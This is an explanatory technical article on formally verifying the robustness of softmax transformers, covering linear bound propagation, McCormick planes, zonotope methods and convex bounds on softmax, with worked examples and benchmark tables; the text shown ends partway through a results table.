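# Formal verification of softmax transformers: methods, tools and what has been certified

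## What does it mean to verify a softmax transformer, and why is attention difficult?

Formally verifying a neural network means proving that it behaves in a specified way on every input in a specified set. Testing checks only the inputs that someone tries.

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words in a text, square patches in an image), represents each token by a vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. The attention step computes, for each token, a weighted average of vectors from the other tokens, and the softmax function turns a list of scores into the weights. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented the first verifier for transformers and named attention as the architecture's most challenging part.

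### Robustness as a positive margin

Correctness is hard to specify for a classifier. Nobody can formally define which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Verifiers therefore mostly work on a weaker property called local robustness, which requires that a small change to a correctly classified input not change the network's answer.

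Write f_i(x) for the score that the network gives to class i on input x, and c for the correct class of the original input x₀. The margin at x is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

m(x) = min over i ≠ c of [ f_c(x) − f_i(x) ]

The network is locally robust at x₀ with perturbation radius ε if m(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin et al., 2024) states the task in this form. A verifier has to show that the minimum of m over this region is positive.

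The norm determines which changes count as small. Image benchmarks usually limit the change to each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), so ε = 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets every pixel change by up to one step of an 8-bit image. Words have no such scale, so Shi and colleagues, in their 2020 work on text, moved a word's embedding, the vector that represents it, within a ball around its original position. They changed one or two words of a sentence at a time. Such a proof also covers any synonym whose embedding lies inside the ball. Repeating the test with larger and smaller ε gives the certified radius, the largest ε at which the verifier finds a proof.

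### What a verdict means

A verifier can prove the property, find an input that violates it, or give up. In competition tables, "unsat" means a proof, because the search for a violation has no solution, and "sat" means a counterexample. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, so even a program that gives up on every instance is sound. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly stricter definition of soundness, which also rules out false counterexamples. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves the property in every instance.

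Complete verification is slow even for simple networks. It is NP-complete for networks whose only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so a method that solved every case in polynomial time would prove that P equals NP. Zhang, Weng and colleagues noted in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. Their incomplete method, CROWN, gave a bound for networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

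Incomplete methods gain this speed by replacing the network with a simpler object that encloses it. They compute a number L that is provably no larger than the minimum margin. If L is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls a violation that exists only in the enclosure a false alarm. Disproving the property requires an actual input with m(x) ≤ 0. The usual way to look for one is a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which follows the gradient of the margin downhill while staying inside the region. If the attack fails, that does not prove the property holds.

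### Linear bounds on a very small network

CROWN is the best-known form of linear bound propagation, and a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how it works. Let both inputs vary in [−1, 1], so that x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,  m = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The true minimum of m is 0.5, for instance at (1, 1), so the network is robust. A verifier starts without this value and first computes intermediate bounds, which are proved limits on the values inside the network. Here z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−2, 2]. Each ReLU could then output as much as 2, so plain interval arithmetic would give m ≥ 2.5 − 4 = −1.5.

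Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. When the range [l, u] of a ReLU's input crosses zero, Zhang and colleagues bound the ReLU from above by the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). From below, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is as tight as a line can be, according to *Fastened CROWN* (2019). The sign with which a neuron enters the margin decides which of its lines to use. Both ReLUs enter with a minus sign here, so a lower bound on m needs the upper lines:

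m ≥ 2.5 − (z₁ + 2)/2 − (z₂ + 2)/2 = 0.5 − x₁

The input x₂ has cancelled out, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic. The right-hand side is at least −0.5 over the box. In a deeper network, the substitution continues layer by layer back to the input, but the last step is just as easy. For the ℓ∞ norm, the lower bound is the linear function's value at x₀ minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

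A bound of −0.5 is still a false alarm, because the true minimum is positive. For general ε, the lower bound is 2.5 − 4ε with intervals and 2.5 − 3ε with linear bounds, while the true minimum is 2.5 − 2ε. The certified radius is therefore about 0.62 with intervals and 0.83 with linear bounds, although the network is robust up to 1.25. So a small certified radius can result from a weak verifier as well as from a fragile network.

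Branch-and-bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the input range of one ReLU at zero, so that the ReLU is exactly linear on each piece (0 on one and z on the other). The verifier bounds each piece separately. Wherever the bound is still not positive, it splits another neuron and repeats.

In the small network, splitting on z₁ gives a bound of 0.5 for the piece with z₁ ≤ 0, which proves it, but only −0.5 for the piece with z₁ ≥ 0. Splitting that second piece on z₂ raises the bound to 0.5 on both halves and finishes the proof. With k such neurons there are at most 2ᵏ pieces, and linear programming can settle each fully split piece exactly, so the process always ends.

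### One attention head, written out

An attention head multiplies a matrix X, whose rows are the n token vectors, by three learned matrices to obtain queries Q, keys K and values V. Row i of Q, K and V is token i's query qᵢ, key kᵢ and value vᵢ, respectively, each of width d. The head then computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

| Step | Formula | Nonlinear operation | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values | Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K, V = XW_V | none | – |
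| Scores | sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d | product of two perturbed quantities | n²d |
| Exponentials | eᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) | exponential | n² |
| Normalization | aᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ / (eᵢ₁ + … + eᵢₙ) | division | n² |
| Weighted sum | oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ | product of two perturbed quantities | n²d |

The factor √d is a constant and the sums are linear, so neither causes any loss. Products are the most numerous of the remaining operations, with 2n²d in each head compared with n² exponentials. Shi and colleagues add another n² products by treating each division as a reciprocal followed by a multiplication. Their sentiment classifiers have four heads and an attention width of 256, so d = 64 if the heads share the width evenly. For a 16-token sentence, one layer contains 131,072 products and 1,024 exponentials in the scores, softmax and weighted sums, compared with 8,192 ReLUs in the feed-forward part. Layer normalization,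 which divides each token's vector by a standard deviation computed from that vector, adds squares, square roots and further divisions outside the head.

A product is nonlinear only when both factors can vary. If only one input word can change, most products in the first layer have at least one fixed factor and are therefore linear. From the second layer on, both factors can vary, because the first layer's attention has mixed the changed word into every position.

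Many classifiers also end in a softmax, which converts the class scores into probabilities, and a robustness verifier can simply delete that one. The exponential is increasing and all classes share one denominator, so class c has a higher probability than class i exactly when f_c is larger than f_i. Only the winning class matters, and the raw scores already determine it. (A property about the probability itself, say that confidence stays above 90 per cent, would bring the softmax back.)

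The output of attention depends on the exact values of the weights, so knowing which weight is largest is not enough to determine it. Suppose a token attends to two tokens with values 1 and −1. Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and an output of 0.46. Scores of 3 and 0 still give the first token the larger weight, but the output rises to 0.91.

### Why splitting never makes attention linear

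A ReLU has one kink and is straight on either side of it. The exponential is curved everywhere. Its tightest linear upper bound on an interval [l, u] is the chord between the endpoints, and Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, gives the largest gap D between chord and curve exactly. With w = u − l and y = (eʷ − 1)/w − 1,

D = eˡ · [ (1 + y) log(1 + y) − y ]

On the interval [0, 1], the gap D is 0.21. Splitting the interval at 0.5 leaves gaps of 0.04 and 0.07 on the two halves. For narrow intervals, D is close to eˡw²/8, so each halving cuts the gap to about a quarter, but it stays positive for every w > 0. The reciprocal in the normalization step is curved in the same way.

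Products need a separate argument because xy is linear in each factor when the other is fixed. Suppose a rectangle has sides h and k and one corner at (x, y). The combination (x + h)(y + k) − (x + h)y − x(y + k) + xy equals hk, but the same combination of a plane's heights at the four corners is zero. Every plane therefore differs from the product by at least hk/4 at one of the corners, however small the rectangle.

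No finite number of splits makes an attention layer linear, but the gaps shrink towards zero as the splits get finer. If the minimum margin is positive by any amount, splitting the input region finely enough will eventually prove it, at least in exact arithmetic. If some input has a negative margin, the same refinement will eventually find such an input. Only a minimum of exactly zero can keep the procedure running forever. The practical difficulty is the number of splits, which depends heavily on where a verifier places them.

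Whether a better algorithm could settle every case is an open question in logic. Isac and colleagues considered networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation function. They proved that a sound and complete verifier for these networks exists if and only if some algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers expressed with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski raised that problem in the 1950s, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still describes a positive answer as a conjecture. The theorem does not explicitly cover softmax, but one direction also applies to transformers. Attention uses only exponentials and ordinary arithmetic, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would decide transformer verification too. By contrast, computing a network's output range to within a fixed tolerance is NP-complete,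 and therefore decidable, for Lipschitz-continuous activations such as the sigmoid. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete.

NP-hardness alone therefore does not set attention apart. Ataei investigated which part of an attention head causes the hardness and found that it is not the softmax. If the values are fixed numbers and each score can vary freely within a known interval, sorting the tokens by value finds the worst case for n tokens in about n log n steps.

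When the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time for boxes and ellipsoids, even if keys and values vary together. The output along any chosen direction is a ratio of two sums over tokens. It can exceed a number λ exactly when the sum of exp(sⱼ)(vⱼ − λ) can be positive, where sⱼ is the attention score of token j and vⱼ is its value along that direction. Because the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so one can maximize the terms separately.

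The problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens, each ranging over a box, when the query varies along with a key. The proof fixes the values, so the output depends only on the score between the two tokens, uᵀMu′, where the vectors u and u′ range over boxes. Maximizing this score is as hard as max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

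Approximation does not help much. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound the output to within 1/200 of its range when the score can vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2. These are worst cases built for a single head, and a trained model need not resemble them. They also rely on the corners of the boxes. The problem is easy again for two tokens with fixed values in balls centred at the origin. Ataei leaves open the cases of balls with more keys or with values that vary.

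## How do verifiers bound the product of two uncertain quantities?

Linear bound propagation needs one plane below the product xy and one above it, both valid wherever x and y stay within their intermediate bounds. In attention, verifiers need such planes for both the scores and the weighted sums.

### Four planes from four inequalities

Let x lie in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. Then x − l_x and y − l_y are both at least zero, so their product is too:

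(x − l_x)(y − l_y) = xy − l_y·x − l_x·y + l_x·l_y ≥ 0

Moving every term except xy to the other side of the inequality gives a plane below the product. Three more pairs of non-negative differences give three more planes. The last column gives the planes for x in [−1, 1] and y in [0, 2].

| Starting inequality | Resulting bound on xy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y | xy ≥ −y |
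| (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y | xy ≥ 2x + y − 2 |
| (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y | xy ≤ y |
| (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y | xy ≤ 2x − y + 2 |

These are the McCormick planes, named after Garth McCormick, who introduced them to global optimization in 1976.

The gap between xy and each plane is the product in the first column. For the plane −y, the gap is (x + 1)y. It is zero along the edges x = −1 and y = 0 and grows to 4 at the opposite corner (1, 2), where xy is 2 and the plane is at −2. The plane 2x + y − 2 equals xy at that corner and is 4 below it at (−1, 0).

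Using the higher of the two lower planes at each point reduces the largest error to 1. This error occurs at the centre (0, 1), where the product is 0 and both planes are at −1. For any rectangle with widths h and k, the largest error is hk/4 for both the lower and upper pairs of planes.

No convex lower bound can exceed −1 at the centre. The product is −2 at the corner (−1, 2) and 0 at the corner (1, 0), so a lower bound can be no higher than that at either corner. The centre is halfway between them, where a convex function cannot exceed the average of its values at the two corners.

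### How the errors add up in a score

An attention score is a sum of d products, where d is the width of the head. No lower plane is above its product, so the gaps between the planes and the products add up. If every query entry has a range of width h and every key entry has a range of width k, the summed lower planes are d·hk/4 below the true dot product at the centre of the ranges. Attention divides the dot product by √d, which leaves a gap of √d·hk/4.

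With h = k = 0.5, the scaled gap on each side of the score is 0.5 when d = 64 and 1 when d = 256. Overestimating a score by 0.5 multiplies its exponential by 1.65, and overestimating it by 1 multiplies the exponential by 2.72.

In the first layer, doubling the perturbation radius ε quadruples the gap, because h and k are both proportional to ε, while doubling the head width d increases it by about 40 per cent. In later layers, the input ranges are already too wide, so h and k are both larger than necessary. Each output coordinate of the weighted sum has one product per token, so the gaps accumulate over the length of the input instead of the width of the head.

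### Choosing one plane in closed form

The tightest convex lower bound on the product is the maximum of the two lower planes, but that maximum is not a linear function. Liu and colleagues point out that carrying both planes through every product would make the number of planes, and therefore the running time, grow exponentially. Linear bound propagation therefore has to use one plane below the product and one above it.

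In their 2020 verifier, Shi and colleagues chose the planes that minimize the volume between plane and product over the rectangle. They showed that a plane that lies below xy at the four corners lies below it everywhere on the rectangle. The volume under a plane equals the area of the rectangle times the plane's height at the centre, so the best lower plane is the one that is highest there. In the example, the height at the centre cannot exceed −1. Every valid plane that touches the product at both (−1, 2) and (1, 0) reaches this limit, including both McCormick lower planes.

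Shi and colleagues noticed this tie, which also occurs between the two upper planes, and took the first solution in both cases. In the example, this gives −y as the lower plane and 2x − y + 2 as the upper plane. Both are exact where x is at its lower limit and least accurate where x is at its upper limit, because of the choice of solution rather than anything in the network.

The formulas need only a fixed number of operations per product. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks searched for its planes by gradient descent, which Shi and colleagues considered too slow for attention. The corner test does not work for division because x/y is curved in y, so Shi and colleagues bound 1/y first and then bound x·(1/y) as a product.

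### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

The verifier still has to connect the planes to the input. The CROWN example with two hidden neurons used backward propagation, which starts from a later value and substitutes bounds until only inputs remain. In forward propagation, a verifier stores a lower and an upper linear function of the input for every value and builds the next layer's functions from them.

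Backward propagation is usually tighter because it can cancel terms before relaxing them. Let p = xy on the example rectangle, with −y ≤ p ≤ y, and suppose that later neurons compute a = p + x and b = p. In a backward pass, p cancels from a − b and leaves x, which is at least −1. A forward pass has already replaced a by its lower function x − y and b by its upper function y, so it obtains a − b ≥ x − 2y, which can be as low as −5.

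The disadvantage of a fully backward method is that it has to relate all pairs of positions, because every position in an attention layer's output depends on every position in its input. By Shi and colleagues' count, this takes on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices for m sub-layers and n positions. Forward propagation needs only about mn, each of which relates one position to the perturbed words.

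Shi and colleagues' method computes bounds forward inside attention layers and backward everywhere else. When a backward pass reaches the nearest attention layer, it substitutes the stored linear functions and reaches the input in one step. This takes about m²n matrices. They compared the three methods on two sentiment datasets, Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), changing one word per sentence. They cut the models' hidden sizes by 75 per cent to make the fully backward method practical. The radii below are averages in the ℓ₂ norm.

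| Propagation | Yelp: certified radius | Yelp: seconds | SST: certified radius | SST: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

On these small models, the combination loses almost nothing and takes between a fifth and a seventh of the time. Part of the saving depends on perturbing few words, because each forward matrix has a block of coefficients for every perturbed position. If all n patches of an image can change, the forward matrices are n times as large as for a single patch.

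### Planes tuned to the final bound

Minimizing the volume weights every point of the rectangle equally. A proof depends on the gap at one point, the input where the margin is smallest, as Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. Which plane is best at that point depends on what the rest of the network does with the product. The next table gives bounds on three expressions over the example rectangle, using each lower plane and then their average, x − 1.

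| Expression | With −y | With 2x + y − 2 | With x − 1 | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy + y | 0 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| xy − 2x − y | −6 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| xy − x | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Each choice is exact for one expression and loose for the other two. For a margin of 2 + xy − x, either McCormick plane alone gives a lower bound of −1, which fails to prove the property, while their average gives a lower bound of 1, which proves it.

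GenBaB, the branch-and-bound framework that Shi and colleagues published in 2024, makes this choice adjustable. For each product, it uses the lower plane

α·(l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y) + (1 − α)·(u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

and a similar mixture of the two upper planes with its own parameter. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so every α is sound. A badly chosen α can cost a proof but cannot produce a false one.

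Changing α tilts the plane about the line through the two corners where it touches the product. Its height at the centre stays the same, so every mixture has the same average gap, hk/4, as Huang and colleagues also observe. But α does change how the gap is distributed, and an equal mixture halves the largest gap, from hk for a single plane to hk/2.

GenBaB chooses α by gradient ascent on the final bound. In the earlier example, xy − x, starting from α = 1 uses the plane −y and gives a bound of −3. The bound rises by 4 per unit decrease in α, so gradient ascent lowers α until the bound peaks at −1, where α = 1/2. For one product on a rectangle, the best mixture of the two planes gives as tight a bound as using both planes together.

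In a network, the verifier differentiates the final bound with respect to all the parameters at once. One layer of the 16-token sentiment classifier has 131,072 products in its scores and weighted sums, and each product has two of these parameters, for a total of 262,144.

Liu and colleagues derived the same family of planes in a different way. If L₁ and L₂ are the two lower planes, their maximum is L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁). Replacing the ReLU with a lower line of slope α, as in CROWN, again gives a mixture of L₁ and L₂, with α now the weight of L₂. This lets them use existing methods for choosing slopes in ReLU networks. Their optimizing version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts the slopes with Adam, a standard optimizer for training networks.

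o-BuFFeT made little difference compared with the fixed planes of 2020 on one-layer models trained on SST, but it certified radii up to 3.6 times larger on six-layer models. It took 33 to 97 times as long, because each optimization step takes about as long as a full run of the older method. For six-layer models on SST, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

Liu and colleagues also tried a quick rule, r-BuFFeT, which picks one of the two planes by comparing areas under the ReLU relaxation. It certified radii up to 1.8 times larger than the fixed planes did and took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long. The gain is hard to explain from the rule itself, because L₂ − L₁ always ranges from −hk to hk over the full rectangle, which makes the two areas equal. The gain must come from how the program breaks ties or from ranges tighter than the rectangle's.

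The choice of starting slopes also matters. In one run, o-BuFFeT started from random slopes and proved the property after about 100 steps, but its margin exceeded that of the fixed planes only after about 600. Huang and colleagues start their version close to the fixed planes. They report that their methods verify 85 per cent of the instances that existing methods could not.

Huang and colleagues tested a second family of bounds, the tangent planes to two quadratic surfaces that enclose xy, a convex one below and a concave one above. The quadratic surfaces have a smaller average gap than any plane, hk/6 instead of hk/4, but the tangent planes lose this advantage. The tangent at the centre is the equal mixture of the McCormick planes. For every other lower tangent, some mixture is at least as high at every point of the rectangle.

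### Products of zonotopes

DeepT, the verifier in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), instead represents the values in a network by a zonotope. Each value is a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms η₁, η₂ and so on, which vary between −1 and 1. The example rectangle becomes x = η₁ and y = 1 + η₂. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses the same rectangle to show that addition is exact: x + y = 1 + η₁ + η₂, which ranges from −1 to 3.

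Multiplication gives xy = η₁ + η₁η₂, where η₁η₂ is not linear. The simplest fix is to replace η₁η₂ with a new noise term η₃ that also ranges from −1 to 1, so that xy = η₁ + η₃. Since x = η₁, this gives x − 1 ≤ xy ≤ x + 1. Each bound is an equal mixture of two McCormick planes, as it is whenever the two factors share no noise terms. A zonotope product of this kind therefore gives the values in the x − 1 column of the table above, whatever the later layers compute.

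A verifier could avoid the loss by keeping η₁η₂ as it is. Polynomial zonotopes do this, and *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) lists multiplication as exact for them but inexact for ordinary zonotopes. However, polynomial zonotopes accumulate higher-order terms.

The slopes are fixed, but the shared noise terms preserve cancellations during a forward pass. In the earlier example, p = η₁ + η₃, a = p + x = 2η₁ + η₃ and b = η₁ + η₃. Therefore a − b = η₁, which is at least −1, the same lower bound as backward propagation gives.

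DeepT's zonotopes are called multi-norm because they can also bound the ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ norm of a group of noise terms. If a perturbation ranges over an ℓ₂ ball in 256 dimensions, replacing the ball with the surrounding box could make the range of a linear function up to √256 = 16 times wider.

For a whole dot product, let the query be c + Bη and the key c′ + B′η, where c and c′ are the centres, η is the list of noise terms, and B and B′ hold the coefficients. Then

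q · k = c · c′ + c · B′η + c′ · Bη + (Bη) · (B′η)

The first three parts are constant or linear, so DeepT keeps them exactly. It encloses the last part in an interval, which shifts the centre and adds one new noise term. DeepT's Fast and Precise variants differ in how they compute this interval.

For ordinary noise terms, the Fast variant in effect bounds each coordinate of Bη and B′η by the sum of its absolute coefficients, multiplies the two bounds and adds the products across coordinates. With d coordinates and E noise terms, the work grows as dE. The Precise variant first sums the coefficients of each pair ηᵢηⱼ across all coordinates. It then bounds ηᵢ² between 0 and 1, and the product of two different noise terms between −1 and 1. Its work grows as dE².

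The vectors q = (η₁, η₁) and k = (η₂, −η₂) always have a dot product of zero. The Fast calculation gives an interval from −2 to 2, while the Precise one adds the coefficients of η₁η₂, 1 and −1, and gets exactly zero. Adding the coefficients lets the gaps of separate products cancel, which they cannot do when a verifier bounds each product by its own plane.

The Precise variant needs much more computation than the Fast variant. For a head of width 64 and 1,000 noise terms, the Fast variant sums 64,000 coefficients for each query or key and can reuse those sums, while the Precise variant needs about 64 million multiplications for each query–key pair. The number of noise terms also grows from layer to layer. With 16 tokens and four heads, the scores of a single layer add 1,024 new ones. A zonotope verifier can merge noise terms to limit this growth, but merging discards some of the shared structure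 that makes cancellation possible.

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. Huang and colleagues describe DeepT as notably more efficient than the backward propagation of 2020 but no better in what it verifies. The two assessments probably refer to different baselines. The 2020 work contains both the combined method and the slower, fully backward one, and DeepT could improve greatly on the first without improving on the second.

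## How do verifiers bound softmax itself?

Once a verifier has ranges for the scores, it needs bounds on the weights that softmax computes from them. The simplest method bounds each exponential, then their sum, then the quotient. Suppose two scores, s₁ and s₂, each lie in [−1, 1]. Each exponential then lies between 0.37 and 2.72, and the sum lies between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing the smallest exponential by the largest sum gives a lower bound of 0.07 on the weight a₁, and dividing the largest exponential by the smallest sum gives an upper bound of 3.7.

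No weight can exceed 1, but the upper bound does because exp(s₁) occurs in both the numerator and the denominator, and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as unrelated numbers. It divides a numerator computed with s₁ = 1 by a denominator computed with s₁ = −1.

### Bounding score differences

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by exp(s₁) removes the duplicate:

a₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

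The difference s₂ − s₁ lies in [−2, 2], so a₁ lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Both endpoints can occur, so this range is exact. LeanCert, a library of verified interval bounds, writes softmax in terms of score differences because this keeps every computed weight between 0 and 1.

With n scores, the denominator is 1 plus the sum of the exponentials of n − 1 differences. The weight is smallest when its own score is at the bottom of its range and all the others are at the top, and largest in the opposite case. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023) proves that no tighter interval for a single weight is possible when the scores vary independently. The improvement over the step-by-step method shrinks as the input gets longer. For 16 scores in [−1, 1], the upper bound falls from 0.46 to 0.33, and the lower bound is just under 0.01 with both methods.

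DeepT, the zonotope verifier of 2021, uses the same rewriting, which avoids the products that Shi and colleagues needed for the division. The documentation of boundlab, a library that implements DeepT's softmax, lists only subtraction, exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal. However, the rewriting needs more exponentials, because every weight has its own set of differences. For 16 tokens and four heads, one layer needs 15,360 exponentials instead of 1,024, and 1,024 fewer products.

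Score differences are especially useful when a verifier tracks how the scores vary together. Let s₁ = η₁ and s₂ = 0.8η₁ + 0.2η₂, where the noise terms vary between −1 and 1. Each score ranges over [−1, 1], but most of η₁ cancels in the difference s₂ − s₁ = 0.2η₂ − 0.2η₁, which stays within [−0.4, 0.4]. The weight then lies between 0.40 and 0.60.

### Making the weights sum to one

Separate bounds on the weights do not guarantee that the weights sum to one. Suppose the two tokens have values 5 and 6. The output 5a₁ + 6a₂ is an average, so it lies between 5 and 6. But if both weights can vary independently between 0.12 and 0.88, interval arithmetic gives an output between 1.3 and 9.7. Replacing a₂ with 1 − a₁ turns the output into 6 − a₁, which lies between 5.12 and 5.88.

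The loss comes from the part the values have in common. With values of −0.5 and 0.5, the same interval calculation gives −0.38 to 0.38, which is exact. Adding 5.5 to both values should shift the output by 5.5, but the calculation bounds each weight separately, so it multiplies the 5.5 by a sum of weights that can be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.76.

Bonaert and colleagues explicitly enforce the constraint that the weights sum to 1 in DeepT, while the 2020 verifier does not. In a zonotope, this constraint is a linear equation in the noise terms. If the sum is 1 + 0.1η₁ + 0.2η₂, for example, then η₂ = −η₁/2, so η₂ can only vary between −0.5 and 0.5. With linear bounds, a verifier can replace one weight with 1 minus the others. Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) do this in *STR-Cert* for networks that read text in photographs, including a vision transformer.

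### Curved bounds on a weight

Besides a range for each weight, linear bound propagation needs linear functions of the scores that bound the weight from below and above. The verifiers of 2020 and 2021 built these functions in two steps, first bounding each exponential and then the reciprocal. In both steps they used a chord as the upper bound and a tangent as the lower bound. Composing the lines from the two steps gives the linear bounds on the weight.

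The linear upper bound on a softmax weight can be looser than a constant bound. The tangent below each exponential should stay nonnegative across the range, because a negative value could make the lower bound on the sum useless. For a difference between −2 and 2, this requirement moves the point of contact to −1, and the tangent reaches zero at −2. The lower bound on the denominator there is 1, so the upper bound on the weight is also 1. The resulting line lies above the constant bound of 0.88 over about two-thirds of the range.

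Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, postponed the straight lines until the end. They first derived curved bounds on the whole weight, convex from below and concave from above. To write these down, let δⱼ = sⱼ − s₁ and

Z = 1 + exp(δ₂) + … + exp(δₙ), so that a₁ = 1/Z

Let Z_min be the value of Z when every difference is at the bottom of its range, and Z_max the value when every difference is at the top. The weight then lies between a_min = 1/Z_max and a_max = 1/Z_min. Let C be Z with each exponential replaced by its chord, so that Z ≤ C.

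The exponential-reciprocal (ER) bounds are

1/C ≤ a₁ ≤ a_min + (a_max − a_min) · (Z_max − Z) / (Z_max − Z_min)

The upper bound is the chord of the reciprocal, but it keeps Z itself instead of replacing each exponential with a tangent.

The log-sum-exp (LSE) bounds start from a₁ = exp(−log Z). Taking the chord of this outer exponential gives

a₁ ≤ a_min + (a_max − a_min) · (log Z_max − log Z) / (log Z_max − log Z_min)

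The only change is that log Z replaces Z. The logarithm rises fastest at the start, so log Z is always at least as far along its range as Z is. This makes the fraction no larger, and Wei and colleagues prove that the LSE upper bound is at least as tight as the ER upper bound for any number of scores.

For two scores, they also prove that the LSE lower bound is at least as tight as the ER lower bound. If w is the position of δ₂ within its range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the LSE lower bound is a_max^(1−w) · a_min^w, a weighted geometric mean of a_max and a_min. The ER lower bound is the harmonic mean with the same weights, which never exceeds the geometric mean.

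The next table gives the values of each pair of bounds for two scores that each range over [−1, 1], when the scores are equal and the true weight is 0.5.

| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear at every step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential-reciprocal (ER) | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp (LSE) | 0.324 | 0.665 |

With more than two scores, the lower LSE bound needs a different formula. Wei and colleagues divide exp(s₁) by the sum of the chords of exp(s₁), …, exp(sₙ), each taken over that score's range. These ranges are narrower than the ranges of the differences, so the chords fit the exponential more closely. A variant, LSE*, first subtracts from every score the score whose range has the highest midpoint. This widens the ranges again but moves most of them below zero, where the exponential is flatter.

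Whether LSE or LSE* is tighter depends on how concentrated the attention is. In tests on randomly generated scores, LSE was tighter when the largest weight averaged below about 0.8, and LSE* was tighter when it averaged above about 0.9. In the second case, LSE* is the same as ER if the weight being bounded is the largest one. In some instances with more than two scores, the ER lower bound was the tightest. The upper bounds behaved more regularly, with gaps about half as large for LSE as for ER. In a test with 128 scores and a small weight, the step-by-step linear upper bound was sometimes over 100 times looser than the constant one.

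### From curves to tangent planes

A convex solver can use the curved bounds directly. Wei and colleagues did this for properties of the predicted probabilities, where the softmax at the end of the network cannot be dropped. They bounded the worst average log loss of an ensemble of five small networks on MNIST handwritten digits when every pixel can change by up to 4/256. The best LSE bounds gave 0.690, compared with 0.726 for the linear bounds. A PGD attack reached 0.407, so much of the remaining gap probably has causes other than the softmax bounds. The curved bounds took about 92 seconds per image with an off-the-shelf solver, and the linear ones took 11.

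For attention, Wei and colleagues wanted to use linear bound propagation, which already handles the products. They therefore replaced each curved bound with a tangent plane. A plane tangent to a convex function never rises above it, so a tangent to the lower bound is itself a valid lower bound, and the same holds for the upper bound with the directions reversed. In the two-score example, the tangents to the LSE bounds at the midpoint give

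0.324 − 0.162δ₂ ≤ a₁ ≤ 0.665 − 0.190δ₂

These lines are as tight as the curves at the midpoint and looser elsewhere. At δ₂ = −2, the upper line reaches 1.05, although the weight there is 0.88. In the tests on random scores, using tangents slightly loosened the upper bounds on small weights and the lower bounds on large ones, but it greatly loosened the upper bounds on large weights and the lower bounds on small ones.

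In their attention experiments, Wei and colleagues compared four sets of linear bounds: the step-by-step ones and the tangents to the ER, LSE and LSE* bounds. They trained three MNIST classifiers against PGD attacks and tried to verify the first 500 test images at three perturbation radii. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

| Network | ε | Step by step | ER | LSE | LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
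| Small | 4/256 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Small | 5/256 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| Small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Medium | 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
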